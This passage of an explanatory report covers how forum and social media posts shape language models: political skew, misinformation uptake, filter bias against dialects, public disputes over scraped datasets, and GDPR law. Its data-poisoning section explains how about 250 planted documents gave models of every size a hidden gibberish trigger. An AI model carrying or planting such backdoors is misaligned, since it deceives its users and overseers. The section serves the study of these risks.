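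Most of the shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the models to the extremes. Training on social media posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. The researchers suspect the gap exists because people on social media argue more about culture and identity, while news covers more economics.

The skew also affected practical tasks when the team fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. Overall accuracy on hate speech barely changed, but scores for particular target groups shifted. The version trained on left-leaning subreddits scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, while the version trained on right-leaning subreddits scored 88.0 and 86.9. The models also tended to be stricter with false claims from media on the opposite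 political side.

Combining models with different leanings worked better than using any one of them. In telling false claims from true ones, the combination reached 90.9% balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds equally, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model. This is a reasonable argument for including several communities instead of searching for a neutral one.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are old models, and the political compass has vague questions and a Western focus. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the training sets of open models and found that every set leaned left. The political stances in the data also correlated strongly with the models' stances. This correlation doesn't show that the text caused the models' stances, but Feng's experiment makes that more plausible.

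### Do models come to believe conspiracy theories?

The most direct test would be to train one model on posts from a conspiracy forum and another on similar posts from an ordinary forum, then compare how far each endorses conspiracy theories. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The gap matters because many links in English-language Telegram archives lead to sites that experts distrust.

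*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) reports a survey in which existing models moderately agreed with general conspiratorial ideas, such as that nothing happens by coincidence or that the truth is hidden from the public, but tended to reject claims about UFOs. The researchers speculate that developers train models to reject particular theories and pay less attention to the general way of thinking. The survey can't show whether models learned that way of thinking from forums, novels or newspapers.

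The closest experiment concerns a single false story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained versions of the model Qwen3.5 on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. In the main test, 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training text.

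The researchers asked each version for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to those ten. The number of assertions after training on the false posts varied a lot between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers.

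The models often lost the figure of 183 but kept the story about arrests. A developer who checked only whether a model repeated the false number could wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing. The same might happen with a conspiracy theory, because its details are much easier to check than the suspicion that someone is hiding the truth.

Testing a model directly can also give a misleading measure of what it believes. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studies models trained on false facts, defines a belief as a preference for one ending of a sentence over another, such as "Paris" over "Berlin" after "the capital of France is". Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals and found that, when tested directly, the models preferred the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick out a capital in a guessing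 game. The false capital won this game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

Some models showed the opposite mismatch. They preferred the right capital when tested directly but gave answers in the game that led to the wrong one. A questionnaire about conspiracy theories could therefore overstate or understate how much those theories affect a model's advice.

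Posts can also teach a belief without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments that trained a model only on the passing thoughts of people who held particular beliefs about themselves. The model's choices shifted on deeper beliefs as well. The experiments weren't about conspiracy theories, but forums are full of similar reactions, such as replying "how convenient" to every news story without naming the theory.

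### What filters remove by mistake

The crudest toxicity filter is a list of banned words. C4 excludes every page that contains a word from such a list, even if the page only quotes or discusses the word.

A classifier is more flexible. People label thousands of comments as toxic or acceptable, software learns which patterns go with each label, and the developer removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Quality classifiers work similarly, so both kinds reproduce the judgement of whoever chose the examples. Xing and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's quality ratings of tweets agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

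Even an accurate filter can remove more harmless posts than harmful ones. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, of which 20 are abusive. A classifier catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 posts. Nearly three-quarters of the 67 posts it removes are harmless. If the members write in a dialect the classifier handles poorly and it wrongly flags 15% of harmless posts, it removes 147 of them along with the same 18 abusive ones.

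In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of web pages and found that C4's word list had removed about 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in white-aligned English. The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including many with nothing sexual or offensive in them.

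Words that are insults from outsiders are often friendly or defiant within a community, but a word-list filter removes both uses. It may also remove a post that quotes a slur to ask how to respond to it. If enough of these posts disappear, the training data has fewer examples of how members of a minority talk to one another, while polite articles about them remain. Li's experiment used C4 as its "clean" text, so the data for its clean model was missing some ordinary minority speech as well as abuse.

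Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can also make models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects, according to a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and others, cited by Li and colleagues.

A toxicity filter misses falsehoods written in polite language. The claim about 183 arsonists contains no slurs, and a long, well-punctuated essay about a secret world government might even score high on quality. A developer who wants to remove conspiracy theories needs to check claims or sources, which is slower and more disputed than checking words.

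Developers can also rewrite bad text instead of deleting it. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had a language model remove toxic content from conversations, including posts from /pol/, and keep the rest. They report that models can learn useful facts from the rewritten text without picking up the abuse. Rewriting a whole training set could take up to about a third as much computing as training on it, though using smaller models reduces this. Rewriting also lets one model's tendencies heavily influence everyone's writing, and it could have the same problems with dialect as filtering.

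### Deliberate poisoning

People who write low-quality posts usually have no interest in AI training, but anyone can register on an open forum and write posts meant to change how a future model behaves. Planting text in a training set for this purpose is called data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model or its training set. Researchers used to describe the danger as a percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which implied that larger training sets would require more poisoned text and that the biggest models would be the safest. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. The documents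 taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in a prompt.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in smaller experiments, where the aim was to make a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

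One person could write 250 documents, but Souly and colleagues put theirs directly into the training sets. On a real forum, moderators would have to leave an attacker's posts up until a crawler visited, and the posts would then have to pass deduplication and quality filters. Those filters would probably catch gibberish, but fluent text would be harder to catch. In one of the experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

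The attack relied on a rare phrase that appeared nowhere else, so nothing in the clean text contradicted what the model learned about it. This does not show that 250 posts can make a model endorse a conspiracy theory. A false claim about vaccines, for example, would be offset by thousands of accurate pages about them. Fewer accurate pages exist to offset a false claim about an obscure subject, such as a small company or a person few people have written about.

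### Glue on pizza

A forum joke can also reach people through retrieval, without a model being trained on it. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, someone searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza. The summary suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. People traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

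In training, that comment would have been one of billions, and pizza recipes without glue would have outweighed it. Retrieval draws on only a few pages, so a single comment can determine the answer. The search was also unusual, so there may have been few serious pages to retrieve. A person reading the thread would have seen that the comment was a joke, but the summary presented it as a recipe.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote later that month that forums often provide authentic first-hand information but can lead to unhelpful advice, and gave the glue as an example. She said Google had limited the use of satire and of users' posts where they might mislead people.

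The fix didn't work in every case. A Business Insider journalist had written about making and eating a pizza with glue in the sauce, and in June The Verge reported that Google was citing her article to people who asked how much glue to use.

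## Datasets withdrawn after users objected

Most people whose posts enter a training set never find out, so they can't object. Between May 2024 and April 2025, users of the social network Bluesky, fan-fiction writers and programmers on Stack Overflow did find out. Many were furious, for different reasons, even though anyone could read what they had written.

### A million Bluesky posts

Bluesky resembles Twitter, but outside developers can build their own apps and feeds for it. To make this possible, it publishes every public post in a live stream called the firehose, which anyone can read without asking permission. On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million posts from this stream, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The files showed who had written each post and when.

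Van Strien suggested using the posts to train and test language models, study reply networks and research moderation. The project page, quoted in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, ruled out impersonating users or extracting personal information about them. Hundreds of people replied angrily, and by the next day he had removed the files. He apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

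The dataset's uploader needed nobody's permission to read Bluesky's stream of posts. Users must accept Bluesky's terms or leave. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) quotes the line "If you don't agree, you must stop using Bluesky Social." But less than two weeks before the upload, Bluesky had said it had no intention of training generative AI on its users' posts. The statement covered only Bluesky, but a user could understandably have taken it to mean that nobody would train AI on her posts.

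The removal made things worse for a while. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reports that other people soon uploaded collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, the largest with names attached. It found at least six more on Hugging Face. The maker of the largest wrote an imaginary exchange in which an upset user complains and gets the answer "Then don't post." Some of these imitators seem to have enjoyed annoying users, whereas Van Strien had withdrawn his dataset because he cared what they thought.

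Commenters pointed out that Bluesky's guidelines require developers to have a way to delete content at a user's request. As with the Discord archive, full deletion is impossible once strangers have copies. Earlier in 2024, researchers had built a collection of 235 million Bluesky posts. According to 404 Media, they disguised the writers' identities and explained how to ask for exclusion. That collection may have caused less trouble because of these measures, or because fewer users heard about it.

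Bluesky said it was "exploring methods for consent". In March 2025 it proposed a setting that would let users state whether their posts may be used for AI training. Like robots.txt, the setting would work only on collectors who chose to obey it.

### Twelve million fan stories

Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit, fan-run website for stories about characters from existing films, books and games. In early April 2025 a user called nyuuzyou uploaded about 12.6 million of these stories to Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, the uploader had gone through the site's work numbers from 1 to 63.2 million and saved everything publicly accessible. About one number in five led to a story. The rest presumably belonged to no work, or to works that their authors had deleted or "locked" so that only logged-in members could read them.

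Each record contained the full text, the author's username and tags such as the age rating and romantic pairings. Margheim (2026) explains in *Experiments in Informed Consent on a Fandom Discord Server* that many fans use a pseudonym to hide this part of their lives from their families and employers, partly because outsiders look down on fan fiction.

AO3 lets academic researchers collect metadata, but this permission doesn't extend to republishing the stories, which belong to their writers. The Organization for Transformative Works, AO3's parent body, had also tried to keep the stories out of training sets. Its *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* says that in December 2022 it added code asking Common Crawl not to copy AO3 again, and that it can't remove stories from existing datasets.

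According to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, fans have two firm rules: never charge money for a story, and never steal someone else's. The upload broke the second rule. The usual remedy, in which the AI company pays the writers, wouldn't work because accepting the money would break the first rule. Payment could also weaken the writers' legal position, which rests partly on not selling stories about other people's characters.

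Hugging Face disabled the dataset after receiving a notice under the DMCA. This law protects a website from liability for what its users upload, provided the site removes material promptly when the copyright owner complains. Fan writers could send such a notice because they own the copyright in their stories, whereas Reddit has only a licence to most of its posts.

The dataset's page shows 2,244 downloads in a month, so copies of the full text probably survive on private computers. Fans also reported re-uploads on other hosting sites, and it is unclear how many remain. Hugging Face itself hosts a list of about 13 million works, the *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, whose stated purposes include training language models. The list leaves out the stories but includes their identifiers, which a reader could use to fetch the text from AO3 again. A copyright notice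 would probably be less effective against such a list.

*Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, records that the same person had scraped several art and writing sites. One of them, PaperDemon, counted 49,382 artworks and 2,950 pieces of writing taken from its site. Many AO3 members responded by locking their stories, which also shuts out readers without an account.

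At least one research team asked authors for consent before using their stories. For *FicSim* (2025), a dataset for testing how well software judges the similarity of long stories, the researchers wrote to each author through AO3, explained the project and invited them to sign a consent form. Authors could withdraw at any time. Asking each author is feasible for a small test set but not for 12.6 million stories.

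### Stack Overflow's answers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers and the largest site in the Stack Exchange network, announced on 6 May 2024 that OpenAI would get access to its content through an API. The open licence on its members' answers allows even commercial reuse if people credit the writer and share adapted versions on the same terms.

Some members felt that nobody had asked them about this use. "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one," one wrote in a reply quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The site doesn't let people delete questions that have accepted answers and many upvotes, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Stack Overflow Could Suspend your Account*. A game developer called Ben replaced the text of his posts with a protest instead, and Stack Overflow suspended him for a week. Bilic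 Arar reports in *Do not delete* that the company considered such removals disruptive and contrary to the site's collaborative nature. The company warned suspended members not to start again when they returned.

Stack Overflow didn't withdraw from its deal with OpenAI, and the protest couldn't have kept the old answers from the company, since anyone who had downloaded the site's bulk copies could keep using them under the open licence. Defacing an answer mainly hurts the next programmer with the same problem. A person quoted by BleepingComputer's Parmar similarly said that people should be able to read what others have said in the past. The protest makes more sense as a kind of strike, since a site that sells access to its members' answers also depends on them to write new ones.

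Members have one fair complaint under the licence, which requires credit to the writer. The partnership provided for attribution "to the Stack Overflow community" inside ChatGPT, and a writer might reasonably feel that this isn't the same as being credited personally.

### Privacy, payment and control

Angry users tend to call all of this theft, a word that doesn't distinguish between objections about privacy, payment and control. Privacy objections concern who learns something about the writer. Payment objections concern who profits from the writer's work, and usually who gets credit for it too. Users who object about control want a say in how others use their text, even if it reveals nothing and earns no one money.

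*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) similarly separates consent, credit and compensation, based on interviews with creative workers. Almost all of them wanted companies to ask before training models on their work. One participant was more comfortable with some uses because the tools weren't yet very powerful, so someone who consented in 2024 might not feel the same way in 2026 if the tools become more powerful.

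The Bluesky complaints were mostly about control, and partly about privacy because the files named the writers. Removing the names would have addressed only the privacy complaints. Fan writers also cared about control, and those with a secret pseudonym had a serious privacy worry, but hardly any wanted money. The Stack Overflow dispute was about consent, credit and who profits from free labour. Privacy was barely an issue there, since an answer about sorting a list reveals little about its author.

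For some users, control over their data includes keeping it open. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines comments on r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit for people who run AI models on their own computers. One commenter called current scraping practices "looting the commons". Another was leaving Reddit because it wouldn't supply open datasets. The researchers classified ten comments as being about the value of the work that goes into data and six as being about a right to keep data open. These are small numbers from an unusual community, but they suggest that Reddit users don't all want the same thing.

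Opting out of AI training can require a person to give up some privacy. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, someone describes trying to opt out of training on a platform's messages. The company asked for screenshots showing that its models had the person's private information. Another person had just learned of a data deal and wrote that two years of their comments had already been used for training under it.

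### What surveys have found

People who complain online may not be typical users. In the best-known early survey, published in 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes asked 368 Twitter users about researchers studying their tweets. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* quotes their findings that few had known researchers could do this and most thought researchers shouldn't without consent. The users' views depended heavily on who was doing the research, how, and on what subject. The survey predates chatbots like ChatGPT, so it is only historical background on attitudes to AI training.

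Three later surveys come closer. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared answers collected in 2025 from members of the public and from people who research or build AI. The privacy campaign group noyb commissioned a poll of German users of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and published it as *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) is a little older and concerns research, but its questions covered group chats that people join through a public invitation link, as they do many Discord servers.

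| Survey | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin | 212 members of the public | May companies train AI on public data without explicit consent? | 90% against, 4% in favour |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 AI practitioners | The same | 64% against, 31% in favour |
| noyb | 1,000 Meta users in Germany | Do you want Meta to use your personal data to train AI? | 7% do |
| WhatsApp study | 334 WhatsApp users | Should researchers announce themselves and get every member's consent, even if the invitation link is public? | 92.5% agreed |

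The results all support the same conclusion, but each has a weakness. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap surveys, so their sample doesn't represent any country. They also asked about copyright holders, so respondents may have been thinking of novels and paintings rather than forum comments.

The German poll was representative, according to noyb, which was considering a class action against Meta when it published the results. The finding that 7% want their data used shows little about how many of the other 93% object and how many don't care. The results on whether users remembered Meta telling them about its plans are more useful for judging consent, because people who don't notice an announcement haven't agreed by staying silent. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users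 remembered the email.

Respondents to the WhatsApp survey mostly chatted privately with people they knew well, and may have had those chats in mind when answering. Still, 92.5% is very high for a group whose link anyone can find, and is evidence against the idea that people who join through an open invitation have accepted whatever strangers do with their messages.

None of these surveys asked members of Reddit or Discord about AI training on their own posts, and there doesn't seem to be a good one that did. In the closest study, *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who used Bluesky or Mastodon, a similar network made up of independent servers. The interviews, held between June and August 2026, were mainly about AI features on those networks, but several people raised training data used without permission as one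 of the drawbacks of AI. One said that a fair way of getting consent and paying for the data could change some of their opinions. Others cared more about who owned the model, and preferred one on their own machine or under a community's control to one from a large company.

A Swiss study, *Public views on research with publicly available data in Switzerland*, found a similar concern with who benefits. Some participants expected public bodies to use such data for a good cause and companies to use it mainly for profit. Participants widely expected to be told about such uses but disagreed on who should tell them, and some thought people should read a platform's terms and decide for themselves. A yes-or-no question about "AI training" therefore can't show whether people feel differently about a university's spelling corrector and a commercial chatbot.

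### A post in a support group

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why people can object to the use of something they said in public. In her theory, privacy requires information to move in ways that suit the setting where people shared it, and secrecy is only one possible rule. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) lists the parts of an information flow: the sender, the subject, the type of information, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the condition under which the information is passed on. For example, a patient tells a doctor about her symptoms so that the doctor can treat her. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the symptoms are the same, but the recipient and the purpose have changed.

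Suppose nordlys74 joins a forum for people recovering from back surgery, which has sixty regular members and can be read by anyone. She writes that her painkillers leave her too drowsy to drive and that she hasn't told her employer, a delivery company. She is both the sender and the subject of this information, which is about her health and her job. She is writing for people who have had the same operation, on the unwritten condition that they will use what she tells them to help her and will be as frank in return.

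When a crawler copies the thread for a training set, the recipient becomes a company she has never heard of, and potentially anyone who later downloads the set. The purpose becomes building a product. By Nissenbaum's standard, this breaks the group's norms even though the page was public. Her post about the frozen heat pump is copied in the same way, but a repair forum exists to spread advice, and its members would probably be pleased to see a tested answer reach more people. Nissenbaum's standard lets us distinguish between these two public posts by the same woman, which a simple division into public and private can't do.

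Nissenbaum accepts a new use that breaks existing norms if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old rules did. A model that gave good advice on painkillers after surgery might help the people the group exists for, but a developer wouldn't need her username or the detail about her employer to build it.

The theory is much harder to apply to a million forums than to one. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) endorses a criticism by Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu that AI researchers often adopt the theory's vocabulary but neglect its principles, for example by turning norms into a fixed list. It also warns that asking individuals for their preferences may miss the collective side of privacy. So even a perfect survey of the surgery group wouldn't fully settle its norms. The sixty members may disagree, and a norm about medication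 that suits them might be wrong for a forum where people discuss the same drugs for fun.

Health researchers have had to work out procedures for getting consent to use forum posts. *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health* argues that agreeing to a forum's sign-up terms isn't valid consent if people can't use the forum without agreeing, because they haven't consented freely. It mentions Kooth, whose users can refuse to take part in research and still use the service. For *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?*, researchers posted a notice on open forums with an address for questions and withdrawals. On private forums they used only the posts of people who had agreed, and they paraphrased every example so that nobody could find the original through a search.

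### The case for using public posts

Defenders of open collection argue that publishing something invites strangers to read it. People who post on an open page can't choose their readers, and we don't normally think readers need permission to learn from what they read. A programmer who learns a technique on Stack Overflow and earns a living from it owes the site's members nothing. People who want a smaller audience can lock a story or use a private group. If they choose an open page to reach more people, it seems unfair for them to complain about some of the people who read it.

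Some forums remind members that anyone on the internet can see what they write. *The Provision of Social Support in an Online Support Forum for Caregivers* studied one such forum, for people looking after someone with both dementia and cancer. The researchers concluded that they didn't need individual consent, but they asked the forum's manager anyway and removed identifying details.

Researchers also can't realistically get permission from everyone. At one minute per user, contacting the 4.7 million users in the Discord Unveiled collection would take one person about 39 years of full-time work. Software could send the messages faster, but most people would take them for spam, and many old accounts are abandoned. Those who replied would be an unrepresentative sample, and leaving out everyone else would leave gaps in the conversations. *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media* explains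 that American ethics boards can waive consent when the risk is minimal, consent isn't reasonably obtainable, and the researchers protect people's privacy.

Asking users for consent can itself cause harm. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers and AI companions, did not seek consent, partly because that would have meant approaching minors about sensitive disclosures. Margheim recounts that Renee Ann Drouin began a survey of a cartoon's fans in 2019 with a proper consent procedure, which gave them her professional details. Within days she was getting death threats.

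The strongest argument against withdrawing open datasets is that students, small developers and critics of AI companies lose access to the text, while companies that scrape in secret or buy a licence still have it. Van Strien received hundreds of angry replies because he had said publicly what he was doing. If a developer had quietly saved the same million posts from the firehose, nobody would have complained, and users would not have known to ask for their posts to be removed. If the public punishes only people who disclose what they collect, fewer people will disclose it.

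This is a good argument for sharing data for research, and for not treating van Strien as a villain. It is less convincing as a defence of how he shared it, since few of the uses he suggested needed the writers' names. The argument that the posts were already public also relies on people knowing how their posts might be used. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) assumes that Bluesky users know their posts are public, but acknowledges that they might not expect researchers to use them. The comparison with a human reader is also limited, because a reader forgets most of what she sees and doesn't hand out copies of it under the writer's name.

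Whether asking for consent is impracticable depends on the size of the group. Margheim wanted to study a Discord server of about 125 fan-fiction writers, which people could join only with a link from an administrator. The administrators agreed first and opened a separate channel where Margheim explained the project and answered questions. The members then voted unanimously in favour, and more of them voted than one administrator had thought were still active. Margheim also wrote privately to everyone who joined later.

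A developer could follow the same steps with the sixty people in the surgery group but would still have problems to solve. The poll didn't show who had voted, so Margheim couldn't match votes to the people who were posting, and there was no rule for how many "no" votes would have stopped the project. The members' consent also covered only future messages, not the server's old ones, which are mostly what a developer building a training set would want.

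## European privacy law and training on public posts

A developer who can't ask everyone for consent may still be able to train on their posts legally in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives six legal grounds for using personal data, including consent. AI developers will most often rely on a different ground, legitimate interests, according to *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), by the French privacy regulator CNIL. This ground lets them use data without consent if they pass a three-part test.

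Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It remains personal data when that person publishes it. The post nordlys74 wrote in the back-surgery forum counts, though anyone can read it, and it would probably still count if a developer pseudonymised it.

### Purpose, necessity and balance

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied the test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Suppose a company is building a chatbot for people recovering from surgery at home and wants to train it on nordlys74's post about being drowsy from painkillers and hiding it from her employer.

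The company must first have a purpose that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. This requirement is relatively easy to meet. The EDPB gives the example of a chatbot that assists users, and the CNIL accepts commercial interests. But the CNIL warns that a vague aim such as "providing new services to its users" will count for less when the company weighs its interest against other people's.

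The company must then show that it needs the data, which it can't do if it could build an equally good chatbot without personal data. According to the CNIL's reply to a public consultation, *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), large amounts of data are not a problem in themselves. But the developer should choose the data to avoid unnecessary personal details. Here that would mean keeping her description of the drowsiness and dropping her username and employer.

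The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the writer's. A regulator would consider how private the information is, what could happen to her if it got out, and whether she could reasonably have expected this use when she posted. To judge what she could have expected, the EDPB looks at whether the post was public, what kind of site it was on, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether she had any relationship with the company. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy isn't enough to make people expect it.

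Several respondents to the CNIL's consultation argued that nobody could have expected AI training before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The CNIL didn't adopt a cut-off date and continued to judge each case separately. Still, the argument seems strong for a post written in 2015.

Like Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the test would probably protect the painkiller post more strongly than nordlys74's question about her frozen heat pump.

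A company that relies on legitimate interest to train on public posts can strengthen its case by adding safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, waiting a while between collecting the data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. The opt-out goes beyond what the law requires, since a person must ordinarily object on grounds related to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. But even this opt-out would do little for forum users who have never heard of the company.

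### The stricter rule for health

A company that passes the test must still comply with Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits using sensitive data unless an exception applies. Sensitive data includes information about someone's health, sex life, religion or political opinions. The CNIL, citing the EU's Court of Justice, says the ban applies even if the company wasn't looking for such information and even if the information is wrong.

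The most relevant exception covers data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The EDPB says that public accessibility alone isn't enough. The person must have knowingly taken a clear, positive step, according to *Development of an AI system*, a summary of the French guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The exception might apply if nordlys74's forum warned her that strangers could read her post and she pressed "publish", but probably not if she thought only the sixty members could see it.

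A crawler can't check this for every post, so the CNIL applies a court ruling about search engines to AI developers. If a developer's crawler isn't aimed at sensitive data, the developer is responsible only within the limits of its powers and abilities. It must try to keep such data out beforehand and delete any it finds later.

Critics replied in the consultation that the court had made allowances for search engines because they help the public find information, and that this reason doesn't apply to training a model. One civil society group argued that developers can't tell sensitive data from the rest, and so shouldn't process personal data on this scale at all. The CNIL kept its position. This compromise is workable, but a developer that never looks closely at its data will find very little to delete.

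### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to running a trained model that contains no personal data, so developers would like regulators to treat models as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) refused to treat all models as anonymous. In its view, information about a forum user may still be "absorbed" in a model's parameters and may be recoverable from the model.

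The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model anonymous only if personal data about people in the training set is very unlikely to be extracted from it or to appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for it. This must hold for every person in the training set, so a low average risk isn't enough. Regulators must consider all the methods someone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the technology available.

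If a researcher can type in the first half of nordlys74's post and, with only ordinary effort, get the model to produce the part about her employer, the model isn't anonymous. A developer can test for this before release, but the EDPB points out that passing the tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. A model that anyone can download needs tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

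The opinion also covers models whose developers broke the law in training them. Regulators can fine a developer or order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. What happens to later use of the model depends on the case:

- If the model still contains personal data and its developer keeps using it, regulators should take the unlawful training into account when they judge that use.
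- If another company uses it, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect the lawfulness of running it.

In the last case, regulators can still punish the original collection. The rule gives developers a good reason to stop models from memorising people's posts.

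### Meta's opt-out

Meta announced in June 2024 that it would train AI on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is Meta's lead regulator because its European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta revived the plan the next spring, relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Users had until 27 May 2025 to object, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). They could also keep their posts out by making them private.

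The Irish regulator let the plan go ahead without formally approving it. In a statement that May, it said Meta had made changes the regulator had recommended, including clearer notices and a simpler objection form, and it asked for a report on how well the safeguards were working. So anyone who wanted to stop the training would have to go to court.

On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a German consumer group's request for an injunction against Meta. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing a conversational assistant. Rouse's *AI vs Privacy* explains that they considered the use of personal data necessary because anonymising so much of it was practically impossible. In weighing Meta's interest against those of users, they reasoned that the posts were already public, that Meta removed some identifying details, and that users could opt out.

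The court's treatment of users' expectations is less convincing. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the court thought users could expect AI training from 10 June 2024, when Meta announced it. The court couldn't establish that users expected it for anything they had posted earlier, but it let Meta use those posts too. Facebook was twenty years old by then, so the earlier posts must make up most of the collection. For those earlier posts, users must rely mainly on the right to object, which is little help to the many people in noyb's poll who didn't remember Meta's notice.

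The court also interpreted the rules on sensitive data in Meta's favour. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, it held that people who share such information about themselves in a public post have manifestly made it public, since the average user must know that anyone can read it. The judges thought, though they weren't entirely sure, that the ban on processing sensitive data would apply to information about someone else only once that person asked Meta to remove it. If kvist wrote on Facebook that nordlys74 was off work after a back operation, she would have to find out about his post and ask Meta to remove the information before the ban applied.

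Lawyers disagree about the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds it convincing and consistent with the EDPB's opinion and the Irish regulator's assessment. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch sees serious problems in how the courts dealt with Meta and wants them to hold AI companies to account (critique summarised in FAU's *Blogged*, 2025).

The ruling was only preliminary, and Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that it doesn't bind other courts. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation, mainly because it didn't consider the matter urgent. No court appears to have given a final judgment on Meta's training since.

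### X and Grok

X also used an opt-out, but the Irish regulator was much tougher on X. In summer 2024 X was using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and many users discovered the opt-out setting only after the training had begun. The regulator applied urgently to the Irish High Court, and in August X agreed to suspend its use of these posts.

The agreement became permanent in September. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes it as a promise never to train Grok on EU users' data and to delete what X had already used. The regulator's own announcement covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. If the announcement is right, X was free to resume training on other posts. At the same time, the regulator asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models, so that there would be some agreed rules for the next dispute.

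On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether training Grok on Europeans' public posts was lawful and whether X had been open about it. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a further inquiry, which concerns sexualised images that people made with Grok, including images of children, not training on posts.

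In Switzerland, which is outside the EU and has its own privacy law, the regulator (the FDPIC) has already concluded that X complied with Swiss law by offering a setting that lets users refuse to have their posts used for Grok. The setting has been available since 16 July 2024.

### French rules for scraping forums

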